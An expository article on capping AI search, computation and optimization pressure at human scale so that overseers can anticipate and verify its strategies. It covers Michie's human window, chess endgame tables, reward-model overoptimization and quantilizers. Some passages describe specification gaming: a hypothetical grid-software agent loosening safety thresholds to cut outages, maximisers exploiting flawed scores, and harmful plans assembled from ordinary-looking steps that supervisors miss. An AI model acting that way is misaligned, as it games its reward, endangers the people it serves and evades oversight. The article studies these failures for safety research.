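# Limiting AI search and computation to human scale so that people can check its strategies

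## What it means to limit a machine to human scale

Some AI safety researchers propose keeping an AI system's planning or computation near human levels. Depending on the proposal, the limit applies to how many steps ahead the system looks, how much computing it does before it acts, how much it stores, or how strongly it selects for rare, high-scoring options. The purpose is to keep the system's strategies understandable to the people responsible for it, so that they can anticipate its actions, verify that they are sound, and learn from them. The limit would probably make the system less capable, since a machine that plans no further than a person may also achieve no more than one.

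The idea goes back at least to the 1970s, when Donald Michie, a professor of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, began to ask whether people could follow what computer programs were doing. He studied the question using chess endgames, when only a few pieces remain. A computer can completely solve some endgames that are difficult even for chess masters.

### Thompson's table

Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories used a computer to solve the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. His table listed the best play for both sides in about 4 million positions, which covered every legal position except mirror images. The queen's side wins from nearly every starting position, and masters can ordinarily force that win against any human defender. According to a report by Michie, quoted by Van Emden and Vellino in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, two International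 Masters played the queen's side against Thompson's table at a computing congress in Toronto in 1977. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried many times but could not win.

Thompson had built the table backwards. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, retells the method as Thompson explained it. The program listed every legal position of the four pieces and marked with a zero those in which one side was already checkmated. From each of these it took back one move, which gave the positions where a player can mate at once, and marked them with a one. Next it looked for positions in which every legal move leads to a marked position, so that the player to move cannot escape, and marked those with a two. After half a day on a Bell Labs mainframe the numbers had reached 61. Each unit is a ply, a single move by one player, so the longest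 forced win takes the queen's side 31 moves. (Friedel dates the work to the early 1980s and counts 1.9 million positions. But Michie was describing the table in 1977, and the Chessprogramming wiki puts the start of Thompson's endgame work in the mid-1970s.)

Other leading players had the same trouble as Berliner and Day. Walter Browne, three times US champion, failed to win one of the two longest positions within 50 moves, and Friedel once watched Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov fail together in a hurried attempt in a press room.

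After their defeat in Toronto, the two masters wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence. Neither Thompson nor his program could supply any. The table paired positions with moves and contained no goals, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Michie called the missing element a "conceptual interface".

### Four programs for one endgame

Van Emden and Vellino, following Michie, compare four ways to play this endgame correctly, one of which is a look-up table. The four differ in how they divide the work between memory and calculation.

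| Program | What it stores | What it does at each move | Can a person understand it? | Can a person carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full look-up table | About 4 million positions with their moves | One look-up | No | Yes |
| Full game-tree search | The rules of chess | Follows every line to the end of the game | Yes | No |
| Rules for classes of positions | A list of rules | Recognises the class, plays the move | Yes, if the classes make sense to a player | Yes, if the rules are few |
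| Rules plus short searches | A few rules, each with a goal | Picks the goal, searches a short way towards it | Yes | Yes, if the goals are few |

Anyone could use the table by finding a position and playing the move listed beside it. Printed like a telephone directory, with 400 entries to a page, the table would run to about 10,000 pages. But the entries don't explain how a move brings mate nearer or delays it, and the move may look wrong even to a master.

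Full search has the opposite problem. The program contains the rules of chess and the principle that what is good for one player is bad for the other. It tries every sequence of moves from the current position to the end of the game, then works back to the best first move. A chess player who reads the program can satisfy herself that it is correct, but she cannot run it in her head, because human short-term memory fails after a few plies and the work grows exponentially with depth. With *b* choices at each ply, a search *d* plies deep has *b*^*d* lines. Even if each player had only two choices at every turn, 60 plies would give 2^60 lines, about a billion billion.

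The two mixed programs start from these extremes and move towards the middle. To get rules for classes of positions, one collects all the positions for which the table recommends a given move, looks for features they share, and replaces the many entries with a single rule. The list of rules is much shorter than the table, but the program must do some extra calculation to recognise the features.

Dividing a full search into pieces allows rules and short searches to replace it. A chess expert divides the endgame into stages, each with a goal that, once reached, makes the rest of the win easier. Simple rules pick the stage that fits the position, and a shallow search finds moves that reach its goal. This greatly reduces the number of lines to search, because that number grows exponentially with depth. With two choices at each ply, six searches of 10 plies cover 6 × 2^10 = 6,144 lines, while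 a single search of 60 plies covers about a billion billion. Human teaching seems to work in a similar way. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the computer scientist Barbara Liskov showed that what chess books teach about certain endgames is less a program than a test of whether one position improves on another. A player with such a test only needs to look far enough ahead to find an improvement.

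Michie called the region where the two properties overlap the human window. A program lies in the window if people can both understand it and carry it out in their heads. The term appears in the subtitle of the paper that van Emden and Vellino draw on, Michie (1982), *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning. II*. Moving from full search toward the table, programs stay understandable at least as far as rules plus short searches. Moving from the table toward full search, they stay executable at least as far as both mixed kinds. A very fine division into stages would still be understandable, but it would have too many parts for anyone to work through. Michie thought the designer's job was to find out whether a window exists for each task and, if it does, to build the program inside it, so that a human expert can monitor the program at work.

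### Why small and cheap is not enough

The human window restricts how a program represents its task, which is different from capping the resources it uses, as the endgame shows. Thompson's table does almost no calculation when it plays, so even the strictest limit on computation per move would allow it. A limit on memory would exclude the table but allow the full search. In *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*, Michie proposed that a program should have a "rule part" that calculates answers and a "rote part" that looks them up, with every calculated answer added to the rote part. A search program built this way would gradually turn into Thompson's table if it ran long enough.

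Limiting both memory and processing does favour the mixed programs, which use a moderate amount of each. Van Emden and Vellino argue that cost alone would favour them too. Memory and processing each bring diminishing returns, so the cheapest computer able to play the endgame would run a mixed program. They grant that this holds only in an idealised market, because even the cheapest real computers have room for the whole table.

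A program in the middle can still be unreadable, however. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, gives an example. Ross Quinlan, a computer scientist from Sydney, had written ID3, a program that derives decision trees from examples. A decision tree is a branching series of tests that ends in a verdict. Quinlan used ID3 on the chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight, to determine whether the knight's side is lost within three plies. Chess masters can take half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong. From 715 example positions, described by 49 features that Quinlan had worked out by hand, ID3 built a tree of 177 nodes in 34 seconds. The tree was as accurate as the best search program Quinlan could write, which had taken him months, and it ran five times faster.

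A chess master who looked at the tree could make no sense of how its features were arranged, though each feature made sense on its own. Michie stresses that the master found not even glimmers of sense in it. He reports that his own laboratory got the same result with other chess material, as did industrial colleagues working on circuit-board fault finding and process control. Yet the program was rule-based, compact and fast, exactly the kind that should fall within the window.

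Michie's remedy was to have a designer break the problem into subproblems and let the induction program learn one small rule for each. WILLARD, a system for forecasting severe thunderstorms, had thirty modules, each with a single rule, arranged four levels deep on average. It could explain its reasoning on request, and over a number of test cases it compared favourably with the US National Severe Storm Forecast Center. So a program can be legible without performing worse, at least in a field that experts already know how to divide up. Making it legible takes deliberate work, though, and limiting its size or speed is not enough.

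### The Hoogovens steel mill

Michie experimented with chess, but he worried about machines that people have to supervise. One of his examples was a rolling mill at the steel company Hoogovens, a story that van Emden and Vellino retell from a 1977 *New Scientist* article by Hedley Voysey. In a hot-strip mill, a slab of steel passes through a series of rollers that make it progressively thinner, and each roller has to turn faster than the one before. If the speeds are wrong, the whole line can stop, which is very expensive.

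Human operators ran the mill at first. Hoogovens wanted better performance and had accurate mathematical models of the process, so it handed control to a computer. The results were not good enough, so the company kept the operators as supervisors, with the power to override the computer if they suspected a malfunction. This failed too, because the operators could not make sense of how the line behaved under computer control. They felt tempted to intervene when the computer was running the line more accurately than they could have. Then they learned to stand back, and failed to intervene when they should have.

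This is one second-hand anecdote without figures, and it doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the controller's opacity and how much from boredom or thin training. But there are general reasons to expect the same elsewhere. In *Ironies of Automation*, a much broader discussion of automated industrial plants, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argues that a computer with fully specified rules decides faster than any operator, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, so when the two disagree there is no obvious reason to side with the human. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

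Bainbridge adds that if people must monitor in detail how a computer makes decisions, it has to decide in a way they can trace, and slowly enough for them to keep up, even if another method would be more efficient. This is the case for a human-scale limit, made for chemical plants and flight decks.

Bainbridge also describes problems that such a limit would not solve. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens. Operators who no longer control a process lose the skill to take it over. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late. Checking also adds work. In an experiment by Ephrath that Bainbridge cites, performance got worse with computer assistance because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and then had to check the computer too.

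### Search, policies and computation

Current proposals use terms from both game programs and language models. Search means trying out possible sequences of actions and judging where they lead before choosing one. Planning depth is how many steps ahead the search looks. In most games a program cannot search to the end, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is. It then works backwards, assuming that each player picks the move that is best for that player, a procedure called minimax. Deeper search usually makes a program play better because it works out more of the consequences of each move before relying on the estimate.

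A policy network proposes actions directly from the current situation, without explicit search. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights adjusted during training. Like Thompson's table, it takes a position and returns a move without giving a reason, but it can also handle positions that did not occur in training.

Many strong game programs combine a policy network with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs a fixed number of simulated continuations, called rollouts, and concentrates them on the most promising actions. In each rollout, the program follows a path down the tree of possible moves, favouring moves that have done well so far and those it has rarely tried. It adds a new position at the end of the path and estimates its value, either by playing the game out quickly or by using a neural network. It then uses the result to update its estimate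 of every move on the path, which guides the next rollout. After the last rollout, it plays the move it explored most. Reducing the number of rollouts limits the search, and with very few, the program plays something close to the policy network's first choice.

Search is only one part of test-time compute, which is all the computation a trained system uses while it answers or acts, rather than during training. A language model can use more test-time compute by writing a longer chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before its answer, or by generating many answers and selecting one.

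Thompson's table shows why the difference between the two kinds of computation matters. Playing from the table uses hardly any test-time compute and has a planning depth of zero. Yet the moves reflect consequences up to 61 plies away, because the mainframe computed them all beforehand.

### What a cap can limit

The most literal way to limit a program's search is to cap its depth or the number of positions it may examine. A program allowed 10,000 positions can spread them over many shallow lines, or it can follow one forcing line for thirty plies and find something nobody expected. A program limited to four plies can examine everything within that depth, but it cannot search deeper, however fast the computer is.

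The amount of serial computation is the number of steps that must be done in order because each needs the result of the one before. A machine can examine a thousand positions in parallel in the time it takes to examine one, but it has to work through a long argument step by step. A serial limit therefore restricts the length of a machine's unseen reasoning but not how many positions it can examine at once. Some proposals would limit the hardware itself to roughly the capacity of a human brain.

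A memory cap can limit what the system stores permanently, which would rule out Thompson's table, or the working storage it uses during a calculation. People are short of both, and the shortage of working storage is what stops them from running a full search.

A system's planning horizon is how far into the future its actions can have consequences that training rewards. It is easy to confuse with planning depth, which is how far ahead the system looks when it chooses a move. A program that looks twenty plies ahead, but was rewarded in training only for what it gained in the next two, has the means to set a long trap but no incentive to do so. A policy network with no look-ahead can still have a long horizon if its training rewarded final victories, so that it plays moves whose point appears thirty moves later.

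A cap on selection pressure limits optimization power, which is how strongly a system selects rare, high-scoring options over ordinary ones. For example, a program might collect moves that club players might make in a position, score them, and play the one with the highest score. The best of five moves will be one that a club player could well have chosen, but the best of five million may be one that hardly any club player would consider, and its score may come more from a flaw in the scoring than from the strength of the move. The program's base distribution is the range of ordinary actions it selects from.

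The last cap is on training compute, the computation spent on making the system. This cap applies more directly than the others to Thompson's half day at the mainframe. However, it would not reliably keep a system readable if 34 seconds of computing were enough to produce Quinlan's unreadable tree.

### Anticipating, verifying and learning

Michie asked whether an expert who was shown a set of machine-made rules could understand them and check them in her head. The proposals for human-scale AI are meant to let people anticipate the machine, verify it and learn from it, but in the endgames, achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others.

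Anticipating a machine means knowing beforehand what it will do. This does not strictly require understanding, since anyone with a copy of Thompson's table can look up the machine's next move. Without a copy, even a correct machine can be baffling. Friedel reports that in drawn positions Thompson's program would sometimes give away its superior material, whereas a human player with the queen would have kept it and hoped for a mistake. The program did this because its table did not rank any draw above another.

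Verifying a machine means establishing that its output is right, or at least acceptable. Full search is easy to verify even without a cap, because the program is little more than the rules of chess. The table is harder to verify. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) worked with a larger table of Thompson's, which covered king and two bishops against king and queen and had about a hundred million positions. They wrote that the only known way to validate it was to build a second table from scratch and compare the two, which they began to do. When they moved their software to a new computer, they found discrepancies that took five months to clear. This kind of checking is thorough and needs no insight into the play, but it would not have helped an operator at Hoogovens with hot steel on the line.

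People learn from a machine when they take away something they can use themselves. The opaque table was more useful for this than one might expect. Friedel once gave the queen against rook ending to a house guest, 14-year-old Peter Leko, who was sure he could win it but failed. At breakfast the next day, Leko said he had worked out the strategy in his head overnight, lying in bed, and he proved it by playing flawlessly against the computer. Leko got no explanation from the table, only practice against an opponent that took advantage of every mistake.

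Rules that people can read may teach more people, and they need not be less accurate than rules written by experts. Michie describes a 1970s project on soybean diseases in which the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen wrote diagnostic rules that were right in 83 percent of 376 new cases. Rules that a computer derived from 307 earlier cases got only one of the 376 wrong. Jacobsen improved his own rules to 93 percent, then gave them up and adopted the computer's as his reference. This is the best outcome that supporters of legible machines could hope for, since experts could read the computer's rules, which were also more accurate than Jacobsen's.

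It is not clear how far such cases extend. John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied king and two bishops against king and knight, an ending covered by another of Thompson's databases. Later tests showed that he had only partly mastered it. For the harder ending with the queen, Michie and Hayes-Michie asked thirteen grandmasters to divide one of the longest winning lines into phases. Three answered, and all three asked that their comments not be made public. Michie and Hayes-Michie called such problems "ultra-complex domains", in which people have no effective concepts and perhaps cannot form any unaided. They hoped that machines could invent the concepts and then teach them to people. Researchers have since tested a related idea, a "cognitive window", on human learners.

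A cap can easily serve one of the three aims and neglect another. A chess program limited to searching two plies is easy to check, but a master can learn little from it. One trained to imitate club players may be easy to anticipate, but it will repeat the errors that a supervisor most needs to catch. Van Emden and Vellino suggest that a grandmaster who merely sees a stronger move on a screen will probably not change his mind, whereas a program that played the full game at grandmaster strength within the human window could give him reasons. When they wrote, they knew of no program that could both play well and explain its moves to a chess player's satisfaction.

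## How limits on optimization work in theory

When a system picks its actions by score, the score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. It is seldom entirely right, because nobody can write down everything people want. Selecting weakly on an imperfect score tends to improve results, but selecting very strongly on it can make them worse than not selecting at all, which is where the theoretical case for limiting selection pressure begins.

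*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example in which a program has three possible answers. Without optimization, it gives the first answer 49 percent of the time, the second 49 percent and the third 2 percent. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score mixes quality with an irrelevant feature that the third answer has a lot of, so the three scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The score is a good guide to ordinary answers, because it ranks the first above the second and the third is rare. But a program that maximises the score will always give the third answer, which is the worst.

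Between these extremes, the program could draw several answers from its usual range and keep the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of draws. Working through the example gives these results:

| Draws | Chance of giving the worst answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.74 |
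| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

The first few draws make the program unlikely to choose the mediocre second answer. Further draws mostly raise the chance that the third answer is drawn and chosen. With 19 or more draws, the program does worse than if it answered at random.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Developers of language models face this problem with reward models, neural networks trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimizes such a score too hard. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and tracked how the large one scored the resulting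 answers.

To express how far optimization had moved a model from its starting point, they used KL divergence. For a new distribution p and an original distribution p0, it is

KL = Σ p(x) ln[p(x) / p0(x)].

The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over outputs sampled from the changed model. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed, and it is measured in nats.

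Gao and colleagues found that the true score first rose and then fell as optimization increased. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain from best-of-N sampling follows d(a − bd). The gain from reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to raise the proxy score, follows d(a − b ln d). Here a reflects how fast results improve at first, and b how fast the proxy becomes unreliable. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

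Larger reward models made b smaller, so they could withstand more pressure. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly moved the peak. In this experiment, the safe amount of pressure therefore depended more on the quality of the score than on the ability of the system optimizing it. However, the experiment compared only two language model sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately.

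Random noise in the score cannot by itself explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then, on average, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in true quality, so true quality rises more slowly than the proxy but keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will favour length, and optimization will make answers longer than is useful.

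In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods too. Leaving out the reward model therefore does not remove the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much pressure a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the true gain is at most

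σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a particular question. While K is small, more pressure can bring more gain. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), the data have nothing more to offer, and further pressure only risks exploiting errors in the score. To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. The best attainable gain grew with the square root of ln M, a formula that accounted for about 95 to 99 percent of the variation. This is slow growth: between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) rises by only 40 percent.

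### From bad answers to catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to explain the gap between a worse answer and a disaster by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot with an untrained network falls over, useless but harmless. A supremely capable robot that maximises a random reward function will rearrange the world to suit that function, and almost any such rearrangement would be terrible for people. Their *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes catastrophe as the loss of benefits that past human activity has built up.

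Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. Designers can patch any one loophole like this, but they cannot list them all in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much information about human preferences the reward function must contain for a fully capable maximiser to be safe. They suggest this minimum could reach millions or billions of terabytes for the grid. The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of others, except within groups of similar outcomes. Real preferences have more pattern than that, so the figure is better read as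 an illustration than as an estimate.

Marklund and colleagues' second result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more hopeful. There is always some proxy and some level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than the harmless but useless baseline, however little information the designers supply. This supports capping optimization, but it doesn't identify the right level or guarantee that the designers' own proxy is suitable. They also concede that constraining an agent limits the value it can produce.

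### A price on leaving ordinary behaviour

The formula that Marklund and colleagues use to limit pressure appeared earlier in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012). Ortega and Braun derived it as a theory of bounded rationality, which means choosing well under limits on time, memory and computation. In their example, a predator would eat an antelope that stopped to compare every possible escape route.

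In their theory the antelope starts with a base distribution p0, the probabilities with which it would act if it did not deliberate at all. Deliberation moves it to a new distribution p, and the move has a cost. Ortega and Braun require that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depend only on probability, that it add up over successive steps, and that unlikelier results cost more. Only a logarithm meets these requirements, which is how KL divergence enters. The agent then maximises its expected utility minus a price on KL divergence:

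Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) ln[p(x) / p0(x)].

To find the best p, define a trial distribution

g(x) = p0(x) e^(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(x) e^(βU(x)).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(x) = (1/β)(ln g(x) − ln p0(x) + ln Z). If we put this in place of U in the objective, the terms in p0 cancel, and what remains is

(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(p‖g).

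The agent cannot change the first term. The second is never positive and is zero only when p equals g, so the best choice is p = g. This choice gives each option its ordinary probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its utility.

The number β limits how far the agent departs from its ordinary behaviour, because each nat of departure carries a penalty of 1/β. At β = 0 the penalty is infinite, and the agent does what it would ordinarily have done. As β grows, the agent approaches a perfect maximiser. In the three-answer example, with the flawed score as utility, the average true quality is 0.86 at β = 20 and 0.55 at β = 200, and it approaches 0.4 as β grows further.

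*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) relates this budget to computation. The agent draws options from p0 one at a time, accepts each with probability e^(β(U − Umax)), where Umax is the highest utility available, and acts on the first one it accepts. This is a form of satisficing, which means settling for a good enough option instead of looking for the best. The average number of draws is greater than e^KL (*Adaptive information-theoretic bounded rational decision-making with parametric priors*, 2015). An agent therefore has to examine more than 22,000 options on average to move 10 nats from its base distribution.

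Limiting the number of options an agent examines therefore also limits how far it can depart from ordinary behaviour, but only if the agent samples blindly and has no results from an earlier search, such as Thompson's table. No value of β naturally corresponds to human scale, because β depends on the units of utility. Somebody has to choose p0 and β for each task, as researchers have done when penalising game programs for straying from human moves.

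### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a cap with a more explicit guarantee in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks at random from those in proportion to their base probabilities. If the base distribution describes human actions, a quantilizer with q = 10% acts as a person would in the best-scoring 10% of cases. At q = 100% it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser.

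The guarantee has a short proof. The top fraction contains a total probability of q. An action's share of that fraction is at most its whole base probability p0(a), or less if the cut-off runs through it. Sampling from the fraction means dividing each share by q. So the probability Q(a) that the quantilizer takes action a satisfies

Q(a) ≤ p0(a) / q.

Now give each action a cost c(a) that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

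Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p0(a)c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. Suppose q = 1% and people acting in their usual way would cause a disaster once in a million times. The quantilizer will cause it at most once in 10,000 times, and that often only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. This limit holds even if the designer does not know which actions are disastrous or why.

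Taylor also proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee for the same expected score if the designer knows only the expected harm under the base distribution. This is because, if a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, all the hidden harm might come from that action.

The proof works only if the effects that the score leaves out are never beneficial. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined the case where these effects may be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad. Ordinary behaviour may then look harmless on average only because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and selecting by score could keep the harms and discard the benefits. Carey proved that in this case only pure imitation has any guarantee.

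Quantilizers also answer an old objection to satisficing. A simple satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold, and one way to pass it is to build a maximiser and hand the task to it. A quantilizer's bound applies to this action as it does to any other. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's result, argues that a quantilizer will avoid handing over to a maximiser if doing so is bizarre under the base distribution.

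Other researchers propose replacing maximization with aspiration-based designs, in which an agent has a target to meet and no reason to exceed it. This removes one motive for extreme plans, but it provides no equivalent of the 1/q bound. A plan that meets a modest target can still be ruinous, so safety depends on how the agent chooses among the plans that would meet it.

### Best-of-N sampling and the limits of KL divergence

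Best-of-N sampling has almost the same guarantee as a quantilizer, with N in place of 1/q. An action can be selected only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its base probability. Taking the best of 100 draws therefore raises the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster to at most one in 10,000.

Its KL divergence is easy to calculate if no two scores are equal. Let u be the winner's rank in the base distribution, from 0 for the worst action to 1 for the best. An ordinary draw has a uniformly distributed rank, while the best of N has the density N u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winners gives

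KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

For N = 100 this is 3.6 nats. A quantilizer with q = 1% makes each of its permitted actions 100 times more likely, so its KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

A system can be within 3.6 nats of ordinary behaviour and still be less safe than best-of-100. Chi-squared divergence is another measure of distance, which averages the increase in probability, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of that increase.

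| Rule | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Highest possible chance of a one-in-a-million disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 3.6 | 49 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 4.6 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Worst rule with the same KL as best of 100 | 3.6 | about 94,000 | 3 in 10 |

The worst rule makes the disaster about 300,000 times more likely, but this adds little to the KL divergence because the logarithm of 300,000 is only 12.6 and counts in just three cases out of ten. Gao and colleagues similarly warned that a very small but well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N sampling for a similar improvement, so the same budget allows different amounts of improvement under different methods. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty to the reward worked much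 like stopping the training early and didn't improve the true score attainable at a given KL distance.

This weakness matters most when the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare actions have enormous scores. Training with a KL penalty can then shift a little probability onto those actions, which raises the expected score greatly but adds very little KL. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-N sampling avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of scores, because the expected score can grow no faster than a power of ln N.

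The same issue arises for machines that search while they act. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies a robot planner that samples many possible plans and weights them exponentially by a reward learned from human preferences, much like Ortega and Braun's rule. The planner can exploit errors in that reward. The paper cites Huang and colleagues, who showed that a chi-squared penalty gives guarantees that a KL penalty cannot. It uses a related bound to derive a limit on the planner's selection pressure, which the planner can check as it runs from the weights it gives the sampled plans, and a threshold at which it should not search at all. Few other results in this field lead to a rule for limiting search itself.

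### Many choices in a row

The 1/q bound applies to one choice. A system that makes T separate choices, each with a quantilizer, can make each action in a particular sequence up to 1/q times as likely. The bound for the whole sequence is therefore (1/q)^T. With q = 1%, three steps give a factor of a million, so a sequence that people would follow once in a million times could become certain. Even with the mild setting of q = 50%, the factor passes a million after 20 steps.

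If each action causes harm separately, the total expected harm grows only in proportion to the number of steps. The exponential bound matters when the harm comes from combining actions. Buying a chemical, renting a shed and reading about fuses are all fairly ordinary, but an agent that optimizes a little at every step may combine them into a plan that almost nobody would carry out.

One remedy is to apply the quantilizer once, to the whole plan, which restores the bound of 1/q however long the plan is. But this leaves much less room for selection. To keep the total factor at 100 over 20 steps, a system that chose step by step could discard only the worst 21 percent of its options at each step. Quantilizing whole plans also requires a base distribution over complete plans, which is harder to obtain than one over single actions. Another possible approach to long plans is to train a system to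 value only near consequences.

### Experiments with quantilizers

Experiments on quantilizers have been small. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues put agents on a grid where some squares gave real rewards and others only appeared to. They compared a quantilizing agent with Q-learning, a standard method that maximises reward, over 100 runs. Both agents observed similar rewards, but the quantilizing agent earned much more true reward, though the amount varied much more between runs. Q-learning tends to settle on whichever square looks best, so a single false square can leave it with little true reward in a run.

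Carey tested the idea on three tasks, using human demonstrations and a deliberately flawed scoring rule for each. A car that had to escape from a valley earned points for being far to the right, so the maximiser parked it on the right-hand hill and never reached the finish. A one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward, so it leaned and fell over. In a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks.

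The quantilizers had mixed results, however, against plain imitation of the human players. A quantilizer that copied the top 1 percent of demonstrations clearly beat imitation on the robot task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. Taylor's guarantee applied only to the pinball game, one of the two tasks where they did worse, so the theory did not predict where the method would help. Carey's quantilizers also had to learn from a limited set of demonstrations, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in that learning.

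### The base distribution, lost performance and the choice of q

A quantilizer can make the faults of its base distribution up to 1/q times as likely. If ordinary behaviour goes badly wrong once in a hundred times, a quantilizer with q = 1% could go badly wrong every time. Nobody can write down a trustworthy distribution over human actions, so designers would probably have to train a model to imitate people, perhaps asking it for the work of a capable and well-meaning person. This is feasible with language models, but the imitation will be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where there are few human examples and an advanced system might be most useful. MIRI also acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions have very good or very bad expected results.

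Another objection is that the cap rules out too many good plans. A plan that one person in a billion would think of is out of reach unless 1/q is around a billion, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. The reply is that the first steps of selection bring most of the benefit. If quality follows a normal distribution and the score measures it perfectly, the best of 100 attempts is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is 4.9. Selecting 10,000 times harder roughly doubles the gain but raises the risk bound 10,000-fold. This is a good argument for moderate selection in work that many people already do fairly well, but it is weaker for research, where a single rare idea may be worth more than any number of competent ones. As a partial remedy, Taylor suggested requiring low impact only in a specified domain and leaving the system freer elsewhere.

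The theory does not determine the value of q. Designers who know the risk of ordinary behaviour can calculate q by dividing it by the risk they will accept. A risk of one in a million and a tolerance of one in 10,000 give q = 1%. But to be 95% confident that a disaster happens less than once in a million times, they would need about three million trials without one. They could instead increase optimization pressure until true performance peaks, as Gao and colleagues did, but that requires a trustworthy measure of true performance, and designers who had one would not need the proxy. In the three-answer example, average quality falls from 0.88 at q = 50% to 0.80 at q = 10% and 0.40 at q = 2%, and designers could not detect this drop from the proxy scores alone.

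### Do these bounds make plans easier to check?

Anticipation benefits most directly of the three aims of human-scale limits. Suppose an observer can list the actions that cover 99.9 percent of what people do in some situation. A quantilizer with q = 1% will choose an action outside that list at most 10 percent of the time. This gain is modest, and it shrinks quickly over a series of choices.

The bounds help less with verification, because they limit how often a system acts in unusual ways but place no condition on its reasons. An ordinary action can still serve a purpose that no observer can see. A harmful plan made up of ordinary actions may even be harder to catch, since a supervisor is more likely to investigate a bizarre action than a familiar one.

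Thompson's table shows that a strategy can stay close to human play at each move and still be one that people cannot explain. Suppose a beginner picks at random among twenty legal moves. Following the table makes its chosen move twenty times as likely, which is a small departure by the standards of this theory, and the beginner might have played any of the table's moves. Over the 31 moves of the longest win, however, the factor grows to about 2 × 10^40, and masters could not explain the resulting play.

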